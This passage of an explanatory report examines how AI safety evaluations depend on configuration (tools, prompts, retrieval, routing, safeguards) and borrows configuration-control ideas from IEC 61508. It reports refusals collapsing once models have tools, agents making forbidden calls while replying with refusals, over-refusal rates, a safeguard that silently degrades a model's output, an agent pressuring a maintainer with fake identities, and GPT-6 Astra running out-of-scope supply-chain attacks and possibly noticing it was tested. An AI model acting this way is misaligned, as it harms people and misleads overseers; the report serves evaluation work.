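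An average over tests can mislead in the same way. The multi-agent scaffold passed the equivalence test overall, but accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.1 points. Map-reduce improved the combined XSTest and OR-Bench score, partly because GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%). But Llama 4 refused fewer harmful requests (83.2%, down from 94.4%). A single score for correct refusals combines these changes, though a safety assessor would care far more about Llama 4's.

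The wording inside a scaffold may matter more than its structure. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied only how forcefully the prompts told the model to check for bias, a change that a scaffold diagram would not show. The mildest version moved BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The most forceful version lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models had become too cautious, and often answered that it was impossible to tell who was responsible even when the passage plainly said. Forceful instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models, with the largest gain, 18.7 points, for Llama 4.

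*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a much smaller study, points the same way. It compares four models' protective responses through the raw programming interface, a voice interface and a text interface, with 30 replies for each combination of model and interface. Gemini gave what the paper calls safety confirmation in 8 of its 30 replies by voice and 28 by text, while GPT gave it in 15 by voice and 4 by text. No model gave it through the raw interface. An operator who tries out a model in its developer's app and then builds on the raw interface may therefore lose a behaviour they saw in the trial.

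Gringras's study has several limitations. It is a preprint, and all its models date from February 2026. He built the test pipeline largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and small design choices may have favoured that model. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce fall to 5.6 points. The study also uses bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal of alarming requests as proxies for behaviours that are harder to measure, such as help with a weapon or deliberate deception. The effects on those behaviours could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

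For agents, the most important limit is that the scaffolds gave the model almost nothing to act on. ReAct's tools were harmless, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of ReAct runs. Near-equivalence under those conditions is weak evidence about the safety of an agent that can move money or open patient records.

### Tools that act

Studies that give the model consequential tools report much larger changes. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests while moving in steps from conversation to tool use. The requests come from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each harmful task with simulated tools for carrying it out.

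Adding instructions that described the model as an agent, with no tools present, made little difference to refusals. When the tools were visible but the model was told to answer in ordinary text, refusals fell in all eight models. They fell further when the model was told to act. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation, 55.1% with the tools visible and 9.6% when told to act. Gemma-4-12B changed least, from 93.5% to 87.1% and then 78.0%.

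The scoring method changed here as well. An AI judge scored the conversations, while a program checked whether the model had called a harmful function in the conditions with tools. The first large drop coincides with this switch, which may well have hidden part of the drop, because the program would have missed harmful advice given in text without a tool call. The switch can't explain the further drop from visible tools to action, because the same program scored both.

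Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found a similar failure without any attempt to trick the model. Two models handled simulated financial transactions under fixed rules in 1,500 scenarios. Both complied every time when they could only respond in text, but broke the same rules in up to 85% of cases when they had working tools. We can't establish a general rate from two models in one artificial setting, but their perfect text-only scores clearly did not predict how they would behave with tools.

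System prompts can shift the behaviour of a tool-using agent by a similar amount. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for jobs in fields such as medicine, finance and law, then asked them for data or actions that the rules forbade. The main prompt stayed the same, but it ended with either no extra text, an instruction to check that each request was authorised, or encouragement to use tools freely. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied between endings by 21 percentage points for the steadiest model and by 57 for the most sensitive. The 57-point difference is larger than the effect of most scaffold changes measured so far.

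Even with the cautious ending, Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 runs in which the final reply refused the request after the agent had already made the forbidden call. An assessor who read only the replies would have marked those runs as safe. The study's criterion was strict, since in most of the fields any call to a sensitive data tool counted as a violation, whatever the model did with the result.

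In the same study, software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted the calls just as often as before. This kind of safeguard protects people without changing the model's behaviour, so the model would still tend to attempt forbidden calls if someone removed it.

Even when a model is instructed to be cautious, what it does can often differ from what it writes. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), safety wording cut the rate of such mismatches from 25% to 3% for a Gemma model, but only to 39% for a Qwen model. Model size did not predict the mismatch rate. A Llama model with 70 billion weights had less than half the rate of a Qwen model with 14 billion, but other differences between the families could explain that.

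### Retrieved documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that adding just one retrieved document could significantly change a model's safety behaviour, and that more documents made harmful answers more likely, although almost all of the documents were safe.

To separate the possible causes, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) wrote harmful questions whose answers appear somewhere in Wikipedia, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* used 346 of them to test five open-weight models. Each model answered with no documents, with a set of documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with unrelated documents.

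All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B gave the correct harmful answer to 15.9% of the questions without documents and to 82.9% with the answer supplied. When the documents were on topic but didn't contain the answer, three models gave harmful responses at about the same rate as without documents or less often, Phi-4 slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. Unrelated documents produced the lowest rates in every model, so extra text alone doesn't seem to cause the increase.

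The models' safety ranking also changed. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents, but the least safe when the answer or on-topic documents were present. A buyer who tested the models only without retrieval would not have seen this change.

An operator can't avoid this by keeping only respectable sources, because it happens even with Wikipedia. A cautious system prompt doesn't fully solve it either. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) tested five models on bias and harm benchmarks and found that retrieval lowered their refusal rates. Safety instructions restored some of the refusals but, with one exception, the agents still refused less often than the models without retrieval.

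Retrieval can also make a model refuse too much. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, mixed harmful passages into the retrieved text and found that models then declined harmless questions, though the effect varied by model. The same index can therefore raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on which documents it returns. In a medical or chemical product, an unnecessary refusal may itself be a safety failure.

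### When a refusal is only a failure

A model may give few harmful answers because it is unwilling to help or because it can't. Unrelated documents probably made the models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* look safe by making them less able to answer. With those documents, they gave correct harmful answers to between 0.3% and 3.2% of the questions, a smaller share than they answered correctly from memory. Gemma-7B looked safe in the 2025 study partly because it was poor at using documents. It refused 22.2% of the questions in a test of extracting and summarising information, where most of the other models refused about 1% or less.

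*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had marked as not harmful, all from small models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model had either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. For the larger models in the study, genuine refusals were the largest group in every language.

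These failures matter for reassessment because an operator may later fix them. The kinds of upgrade that raised scores on ordinary tasks, such as a better search index, a translation tool or a scaffold that catches errors, could also turn a failed harmful answer into a working one. The model would be just as willing to help as before, but its earlier safety score would have depended on a weakness that the upgrade removed.

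## What is the assessed item?

A model can score far higher with a different scaffold and refuse far fewer harmful requests once it has tools, so a claim about its capability or safety is incomplete unless it specifies the configuration. Saying "this model is acceptably safe" without specifying one is like saying "this bridge is strong enough" without giving the load.

### A configuration as a list

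An assessor can write the eight parts of a deployed system as a list:

*c* = (*w*, *p*, *t*, *r*, *s*, *i*, *g*, *e*)

The letters stand for weights, system prompt, tools, retrieval, scaffold, inference settings, safeguards (*g*, for guards) and environment. Two systems have the same configuration only if all eight entries match, so editing one word of the system prompt produces a new configuration.

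Let *R*(*c*) be the risk of some harm under configuration *c*, and *L* the highest risk the assessor will accept. A test gives evidence about *R*(*c*) for the configuration that ran. A safety claim has to cover more than that, because the document index changes daily and users choose some of the settings. It has this form:

For every configuration *c* in the set *C*, *R*(*c*) ≤ *L*.

The assessor defines *C* by stating which entries are fixed, which may vary, and within what limits. For the factory's maintenance agent, the statement might look like this:

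| Entry | Status | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed | One named version from the developer |
| System prompt | May vary | Any wording that keeps the ban on clearing machines for use |
| Tools | Fixed | Manual search and calendar |
| Retrieval | May vary | Current manuals that a named engineer has approved |
| Scaffold | Fixed | One release of the program |
| Inference settings | May vary | Low randomness, and at most ten model calls per request |
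| Safeguards | Fixed | Both classifiers, the monitoring and the access limit stay on |
| Environment | May vary | This factory's staff and machines, with no link to the machine controls |

If a clerk files an outdated manual, the system leaves *C*, and the assessment no longer supports the answer the technician gets.

Separate limits for each entry aren't always enough, because the entries interact. Suppose the factory wants the freedom to add a tool that clears machines for use. Adding the tool does little harm while the access limit blocks changes to a machine's status, and removing the limit does little harm if no tool can change the status, but making both changes is dangerous. The assessor therefore has to add a joint condition that allows such a tool only while the access limit is on.

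When asked what they assessed, people usually name the weights, a deployed system or a stated set of configurations, and each answer amounts to a different choice of *C*. Assessing the weights means fixing *w* and letting everything else vary. Assessing a deployed system means fixing all eight entries as nearly as possible, so that *C* has a single member. A stated set of configurations falls between these extremes.

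### The argument for the weights

Weights are the most stable entry in the list, and people can identify them exactly. A developer can confirm that two copies match by comparing their checksums, which are short numbers computed from the whole file.

Weights can also be run outside the product they were tested in. A thief can copy them, or a customer can build them into something else. Whoever runs them then doesn't have to keep the original prompt, classifiers or access limits.

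The last premise is that any set of weights has a capability ceiling, reached with the best combination of prompt, tools, scaffold and settings. If the model can't cause a certain kind of harm even with that combination, no product built on the weights can, and one assessment covers them all.

The best objection is that weights alone do nothing. A program has to feed them text, and it supplies at least a prompt and some inference settings, so every result "for the weights" is a result for a configuration. Maximum capability doesn't depend on the weights alone either, since a tool can add capability of its own, as a chess engine would to a model that plays chess badly. OpenAI makes its claim about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability conditional in this way, writing that the model can find unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access".

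Someone who favours assessing the weights can reply that this is the purpose of elicitation. The assessor looks for the configuration that gets the most out of the weights and reports that result. This is sound in principle, but a test can find only a lower bound on the weights' maximum capability, because somebody may later build a better scaffold. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, likewise describes its latest hacking results as showing the models' minimum capabilities.

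Making this reply also means abandoning the original position, because "the most that anyone could get out of these weights" is a claim about a very large set of configurations. The point about theft still holds, though, because that whole set is what matters if someone steals the file.

### The argument for the deployed system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the best-known argument for assessing the whole system. They argue that whether an output does harm depends on the circumstances in which someone uses it, and that the model usually has no information about those circumstances. Work on the model alone therefore can't settle whether its use is safe.

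Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal never shows to the model. A model could refuse all such requests only by refusing to write emails, which would also block legitimate marketing. Disinformation works similarly. They cite research in which true but misleading posts did 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

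They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They apply this mainly to misuse, and less strongly to accidents and bias. They accept that training the model to refuse makes sense for outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children. They also want testers to keep attacking models, mainly as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

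The premise about missing context has weakened since March 2024, when a person usually had to assemble an attack from a model's separate answers. In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrote malicious code for a real open-source project, created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The agent lacked little context because it had created most of it. The incident still supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, because AISI had given the agent open internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber classifiers, and a human reviewer stopped the attack.

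Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. OpenAI, for example, combines refusals trained into the weights with classifiers around the system and later detection of abuse. But where to put a protection is a separate question from what to assess. Although developers train refusals into the weights, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals largely disappeared once it had tools, so an assessor has to test even a model-level protection inside a system.

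More seriously, one model is used in many systems that its developer never sees. If only deployed systems were assessed, every factory with a maintenance agent would have to find out for itself whether the model helps people make weapons. Thousands of operators would repeat the same work, and most would lack the skill to do it. Some harm also happens outside any product. The configuration in AISI's incident was not commercially available, yet it acted against real people.

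An advocate of system-level assessment can answer by dividing the work. The developer tests what all the systems have in common and publishes the conditions under which its results hold, and each operator checks that their own system meets those conditions. This arrangement is sensible, but it requires the developer to make a claim about the set of all systems that meet the conditions.

### The argument for a stated set

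Developers release a model for use in many configurations, and the risk differs between them. An assessor can gather good evidence about some and very little about others. The assessed item should therefore be the set of configurations that the evidence supports, and the safety conclusion should apply only to that set. AISI similarly defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context".

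Treating the assessed item as a set of configurations does not determine which configurations belong in the set. A developer could include only those in which its model passes, say with every classifier on and no way to run code, and then sell the model to operators who connect it to a command line. It could also define the set so broadly that no practical amount of testing would support the claim, since testing can only sample the set.

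One defensible way to draw the boundary is to treat an entry as fixed only if a named party can hold it fixed and would notice if it changed. Every other entry must vary over the range people can be expected to use. A developer that serves its model over a network can hold the weights and its own classifiers fixed, and can cap reasoning per request. It usually can't hold an operator's tools fixed, so its set of configurations must include the tools operators are likely to connect. People will still argue about what is likely, but under this rule the developer has to justify each configuration it leaves out.

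Security certification already works with declared boundaries. The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is a scheme for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The developer writes a document called the security target, which identifies the *target of evaluation* (the exact hardware or software being evaluated and its user guidance). It also lists the threats, the security requirements, and the assumptions about the environment, for instance that administrators are trained and trustworthy.

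The target of evaluation can be smaller than the product on sale. Every configuration that the target allows must meet the requirements, so developers often write special guidance that tells customers to switch certain options off. Suppose a developer has a firewall evaluated with remote administration disabled. A customer who enables it is running the certified product outside its certified configuration.

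A similar document for an AI model would at least let buyers see where the boundary is. But a developer could still choose a target so narrow that few customers run it, which is a known weakness of the scheme. AI models add two difficulties. A system prompt can be any text, unlike a firewall's finite list of options, and a company that sells a chatbot to the public can't assume that its users are trained and trustworthy.

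### How the EU Code of Practice mixes the answers

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and developers can follow a code of practice to comply. The code is voluntary, according to its drafters' statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet these duties.

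Recital (b) of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models "and not AI systems". It adds that a developer assessing a model should also consider how the surrounding system is built, what other software people may combine with the model, and how much computation the model can use when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. The legal duty is attached to *w*, but the developer has to consider how *s*, *t* and *i* might vary.

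The commitments that follow draw on all three answers. Commitment 6 has developers protect the weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them, so there the assessed item is the weights themselves. Under Measure 3.5, a developer that runs its own products has to monitor the model as part of those products. The same measure requires developers to give outside evaluators the most capable version on the market, along with the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations.

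The report that a developer must send to the EU's AI Office comes closest to a stated set. It covers:

- the versions on sale and how their mitigations differ, along with the system prompt (Measure 7.1)
- the foreseeable conditions under which the safety justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2)
- the assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into systems (Measure 7.3)
- a comparison of the risk with mitigations in place and the risk with the model fully elicited (also Measure 7.3)

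This mixture makes sense because different harms call for different sets of configurations. A thief can run the weights in any configuration, while a customer who reaches the model over a network can change only some of the entries. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is the weak point, because a developer could claim in good faith that it hadn't foreseen a scaffold nobody had written yet. That excuse would be poor if the new scaffold only kept the model's earlier reasoning, as in ARC Prize's test of Astra. Measure 4.1 gives some protection by requiring developers to add a safety margin for weak elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment.

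### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here* (Birchler, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that they are "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that paying subscribers can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is reserved for a trusted access programme for scientists and security researchers.

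Anthropic's decision to sell Fable but restrict Mythos makes sense because, although the weights are the same, *g* differs, and so does the group of users in *e*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which introduced the previous pair in June, warned that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage. An assessor who treats the weights as the item can reach only one verdict for both models. If the weights are too dangerous for the public, Anthropic shouldn't sell Fable, and if they are safe enough, it has no reason to restrict Mythos.

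The natural item to assess is a set with two named parts, Fable and Mythos, and a record of which evidence applies to which part. Tests of what the weights can do with the safeguards off are relevant to both products, so treating them as unrelated systems would waste evidence. Tests of whether the classifiers stop an attacker support only the release of Fable, and checks on who gets access support only the release of Mythos.

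Safeguards can also affect ordinary work. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench and that Anthropic attributed the loss to Fable's cyber safeguards. A buyer who read Mythos's score as a score for "the model" would slightly overestimate Fable.

Sometimes an outside tester can't find out what *g* contains. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 that makes the model less useful, without notifying the user, when it detects an attempt to build a competing frontier AI. A tester whose work resembled such an attempt might record a low score and wrongly attribute it to the weights.

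### A result with the classifiers off

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation, with its cyber classifiers switched off, for supply chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, outside the scope of its task, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the prompt to state that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

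The 29.2% rate applies to one configuration, with AISI's prompt, AISI's simulated internet and no classifiers. It isn't the rate for the product on sale, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. But classifiers can miss an attack, and someone who stole the model wouldn't run them, so any set of configurations meant to cover those events should include the one without classifiers.

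AISI switches classifiers off to find the most a model can do. This usually works well for capabilities, since a safeguard that blocks requests will rarely make a system more capable. Results about a model's tendencies are harder to apply outside the test. AISI considers the main limitation of the Astra result to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. The rate in a real environment could therefore be higher or lower, even with the same weights, prompt and safeguards.

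AISI's newest result, from December 2026, differs from real use in several entries. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the protected part of a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, again with its safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security staff responded to the attack, one of Windows' protections was off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions made the network easier to attack than a well-defended one. But AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. If "pre-release" means that training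 continued after the test, then *w* differs as well.

### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download loses control of every other entry in the configuration. Under the rule that ties the boundary to control, the assessed set must then include any prompts, tools and scaffolds that people are likely to use, with no safeguards in place. It must also include altered weights, because people can train a downloaded model further. Publishing weights is the case that best supports treating them as the assessed item, but even here the set includes more than the published file.

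When a model's weights are published, the only protections that remain are those inside the weights. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts limits on capability into three layers: the training data, the weights, and the system that screens inputs, outputs and actions. Publishing the weights removes the system layer. The effects of the data layer may survive, but perhaps not for long. In a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, AISI found the filtering effective but not necessarily durable against further training.

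Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much risk publishing a model adds to what existing models and other technology already allow. They also point out that a developer who publishes a model gives up monitoring queries and identifying misuse afterwards, which they consider far easier than building safety into the model.

An operator can still assess their own product. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can fix all the entries except parts of the environment, and may have a strong case for that one system. The hospital and the developer make claims about the same weights, but the developer's claim covers a far larger set of configurations, and evidence for the hospital's claim gives it almost no support.

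### A product that routes requests

Some products contain more than one model. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request on certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. In such a product, *w* is a pair of weight files, and the rule that chooses between them must be recorded as a separate part of the configuration.

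Assessing both models separately leaves out the router. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 950 are ordinary and 50 are risky. The main model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of risky ones, while the fallback model gives harmful answers to 4% of risky ones. If the router sends all 50 risky requests to the fallback, the product gives about 3 harmful answers (0.95 from the main model and 2 from the fallback). If an update makes the router miss half of the risky requests and send them to the main model, the total rises to about 7 (5.95 from the main model and 1 from the fallback). The update more than doubles the number of harmful answers without changing either model's weights.

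Users may not be able to tell a routing change from a change in the weights. According to paddo, many people believed in July that Fable 5 had become less capable, until an outside benchmark showed that the weights had not changed and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, paddo adds, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. If that is right, an assessor who tested only the main model would have missed them all.

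## Can prompts and tools be controlled like configuration data?

Manufacturers of safety equipment already get approval for a whole set of configurations at once, because they sell one certified product to many customers who set it up differently. A typical example is a laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across the floor around an industrial robot and stops the robot when somebody steps into a protected zone. The manufacturer can't know the layout of every customer's floor, so the customer sets the range, resolution and zones for a particular robot cell, as Analog Devices' *Functional Safety of Data Configured Devices* explains.

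These settings matter as much as the scanner's code. If a customer draws the zone half a metre too short, a scanner that works perfectly may still stop the robot too late. Analog Devices, a chip maker, treats any data that influences a safety function as safety-related. Somebody has to specify that data, control how it is entered, verify and validate it, and protect it from unauthorised change.

If prompts and tools worked like the scanner's settings, a developer could have a model approved once and let operators configure it within stated limits.

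### Permitted ranges and authorised combinations

Where configuration data expresses a safety requirement, The 61508 Association tells assessors to check that the developer has stated that requirement as permitted ranges and authorised combinations of the operating parameters. The data must also be compatible with the underlying software, and the product must protect its parameters against corruption, unauthorised changes, and values that are invalid, out of range or late.

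Suppose a scanner can watch a zone of 1 to 5 metres at a resolution of 30, 50 or 70 mm, but the 30 mm setting works only up to 3 metres. A 5-metre zone and a 30 mm resolution are each permitted on their own, but the list of authorised combinations leaves out the pair. Analog Devices gives the example of a user who selects a low-power mode together with a high gain that needs more power. The rule that allows the factory's maintenance agent to use a tool for clearing machines only while the access limit is on would also define an authorised combination.

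Ranges save a lot of testing because the values lie on a scale. This scanner has 401 possible zone lengths, in steps of 1 cm. The engineers know how its program uses the length, so they can test the two ends and a few values in between, then infer the results for the rest.

### The grid in Annex G

Annex G of IEC 61508-3:2010 gives guidance for systems whose underlying functions already meet the standard and whose behaviour then depends on data. IEC labels the annex informative, so developers don't have to follow it, though The 61508 Association expects them to consider it.

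The annex sorts these systems on a grid by how much of the application the customer can configure and how expressive the configuration language is. At the simple end, the customer adjusts a few values, such as a pressure sensor's measuring range and alarm levels. In the middle are limited variability languages, which Neuron Automation's *LVL* defines as languages for combining predefined library functions. An engineer might use one to connect a sensor input to a timer and the timer to an alarm. At the other end, the customer writes in an ordinary programming language.

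The grid has six boxes, numbered G2 to G7, and the demands rise along both axes. For G2, which covers systems with only a few parameters, Analog Devices lists four basic demands:

- specify the data items
- verify that the right data is in the running system
- validate all combinations of the data
- prevent any changes after configuration.

G3 still involves only data, but much more of it. A railway signalling system, for example, can use the same software everywhere and take the local track layout, routes, train lengths and maximum speeds as data. The developer must also check that the data is consistent and follows rules, and validate the data model by confirming that it matches the real track. A consistency check might confirm that every signal named in a route appears in the layout, and a rule might forbid two crossing routes from being open at once.

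This approach works even when there are too many combinations to test one by one. A station with 40 sets of points, each with two positions, has about 1.1 trillion possible settings. Engineers can prove mathematically that none of them breaks a given rule, because every entry in the data has an exact meaning.

In the process industries, the choice of programming language determines whether engineers can work under the sector's own standard, IEC 61511, or must follow the longer rules of IEC 61508, according to the consultancy Kenexis.

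Data needs this attention because it can go wrong in many ways. Analog Devices lists impossible values, wrong units, corruption during download, settings for a feature the device doesn't have, and missing entries, such as an obstacle left out of an air traffic database. Data safety guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a network of safety engineers, lists accidents in which data may have been a cause, including one involving the torque calibration parameters of an A400M aircraft (SCSC, 2025).

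### The third edition

IEC had not published the standard's third edition by mid-November 2026. Until it does, the 2010 annex applies.

The new edition separates guidance on data-driven systems from guidance on limited variability programming. In a draft that IEC circulated in February 2025, which may differ from the final text, Annex G sorts systems by whether their functions are fixed, limited or open, and by whether the customer configures or programs them. A short new Annex J covers data-driven systems, with separate guidance for those with minimal parameters and those with comprehensive configurability. Both annexes are informative. Analog Devices expects the split to make the guidance clearer without changing the requirements much.

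Annex H, which is mandatory in the draft, covers off-line support tools. These are programs that people use to develop or test software, not functions that the running system calls. A program that an operator uses to write and edit system prompts would probably count as one.

### Where the parts of an AI system fit

| Part | Closest match on the grid | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | A parameter with a few values | Performance may not change steadily from one value to the next |
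| Tool switch | A parameter with two values | The tool can add new abilities, and its supplier may change it |
| Document index | A large data set, like a railway layout | The contents change often, and the model may treat a passage as an instruction |
| Workflow built from ready-made blocks | A limited variability language | A block that calls the model has no predictable output |
| Scaffold code | An ordinary programming language | Few differences; the usual rules for software apply |
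| System prompt | An ordinary programming language, judged by what it can express | No specification defines what each sentence does |

In a G2 system, a setting can only select among functions that the manufacturer built in, and can't define new behaviour. A switch that turns on a calendar comes close to this, but one that turns on code execution gives the model a full programming language. An assessor therefore has to place a tool switch on the grid according to what the tool can do, even though the switch itself is only on or off.

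The system prompt is harder to classify. Its author can set an order of steps and add conditions, such as "if the technician reports a fault, search the manual before you answer", which makes it more like a program than a parameter. But a programming language has rules that fix what each statement does. A compiler rejects a statement that breaks them, and a correct compiler for another processor should preserve the program's meaning. A prompt has no such rules, and its effect can depend on the model's weights. Gringras's forceful instructions to check for bias, for example, lowered accuracy far more in some models than in others, even though the text was identical.

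Prompts also lack a boundary between configuration and input. A laser scanner receives its settings through a configuration program and detects people with its beam, so a person who walks through its detection zones can't change them. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and the retrieved documents all as text. If a document in the factory's index contains the sentence "technicians may skip this test", the model may act on it as though the factory had written it in the system prompt. Locking the prompt file therefore only partly meets the requirement to prevent changes after configuration.

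Engineers once used data to configure a system and then left it configured (SCSC, 2018), but developers now use data much more widely. A document index updated daily is an extreme case. G3's checks on consistency and rules could still catch some errors in it, such as two current versions of the same manual, but they couldn't show what the model would do with a new passage.

A more basic problem is that Annex G assumes the underlying system already meets IEC 61508. The scanner's manufacturer has shown that the program reads a zone length correctly and acts on it in time, so the customer only has to set the right length. No one has shown anything comparable for how a model's weights process a prompt, so the safety case would lack that evidence even if the prompt were perfectly controlled.

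### Validating all combinations

For a system with only a few parameters, the developer is supposed to validate every combination of the data. Suppose an operator can switch ten tools on or off, choose among three levels of reasoning effort, and use any of four approved prompts. The number of configurations is:

2¹⁰ × 3 × 4 = 1,024 × 12 = 12,288

Because a model's output varies between runs, one test of each won't do. If a configuration passes 300 independent trials without a failure, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. This roughly matches the lower end of SIL 2. The total is:

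12,288 × 300 = 3,686,400 runs

Li and colleagues recorded a cost of $4.66 per task for GPT-6 Astra on command-line work. At that rate, 3.7 million runs would cost about $17 million. Simple questions would cost far less, but showing a failure rate below 0.1%, the upper end of SIL 2, would take about 3,000 trials per configuration, or 37 million runs. An eleventh tool would double the number of configurations, and new weights would require running the tests again.

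Even testing every configuration would let some bad ones through. If all 12,288 failed exactly 1% of the time, about 600 would still pass 300 trials each without a failure, and an operator who looked only for perfect results would accept them.

A standard way to reduce such numbers in software testing is to choose a small set of configurations in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Here, fewer than 20 configurations would be enough, which means fewer than 6,000 runs. The method works well when most faults depend on one or two settings, but it can miss faults that depend on three. For example, it could miss a leak of personal data that happens only when an agent can read customer records, can send email, and is prompted to finish every task without asking.

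In ordinary equipment, engineers can also leave out combinations of settings they know don't interact. A scanner's network address, for example, has no effect on the length of its protective zone. Such shortcuts are much harder to justify for a language model, because the descriptions of all available tools usually go into the same text. The refusal tests by Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that a tool can affect an answer even if the model never calls it.

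### What an AI operator can copy

The administrative side of configuration control carries over well to prompts and tools. A system prompt is a text file, so an operator can give each version a number and compute its checksum. The operator can do the same for tool descriptions, scaffold releases and approved copies of the document index. It can also require a named person to authorise every change, and can block edits by anyone else.

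As with configuration data, it is possible to check that the running system has the right prompt and tool descriptions. Before each call to the model, the scaffold can compare their checksums with the approved values and stop if they differ. The 61508 Association expects newly loaded data to replace earlier versions "completely and correctly". An operator with several servers needs to confirm this for prompts on every server, since one with an old prompt would behave differently from the others.

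A prompt is easy to roll back to an earlier approved version. But restoring the text won't restore the old behaviour if the developer has since changed the model's weights. It also won't undo anything the agent has already done, such as booking a test or sending an email. If an outside supplier runs a tool, the operator may be able to detect a new tool description but not a change in the supplier's code.

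Permitted ranges work for the requests a model sends to its tools, because these requests have a fixed structure that a program can check. The factory's calendar tool could accept only machine numbers that exist and dates within the next 30 days. The 61508 Association's checks for data that passes between software and external systems apply here almost unchanged, including those for late values, response times and full storage. The scaffold enforces these limits whatever the prompt contains.

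### Where ranges and impact analysis fail

Prompts have no scale on which to set a permitted range. An engineer who has tested zones of 2 and 3 metres can reason about 2.5 metres, but an assessor can't predict a prompt's effect by placing it halfway between two others. A person can recognise whether a prompt meets a limit such as "any wording that keeps the ban on clearing machines", but that limit doesn't give a tester the ends of a range or show that everything between them is safe.

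Even when a setting has a scale, results at two points may not predict the result between them. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did much worse with low reasoning effort than with either none or medium, so an assessor who tested only none and medium would have overestimated its performance at low. The games measure skill rather than safety, but the assessor can't assume that safety changes more smoothly.

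Impact analysis fails for a related reason. For the blade's control program, the analysis could exclude the display module. If the factory adds "keep answers short" to its agent's prompt, the agent might leave out a required test, search the manual less often, or just write shorter sentences. All of this behaviour comes from the same weights, so the analysis has to list the whole model as affected, and every earlier test of what the model writes or chooses to do is open to doubt.

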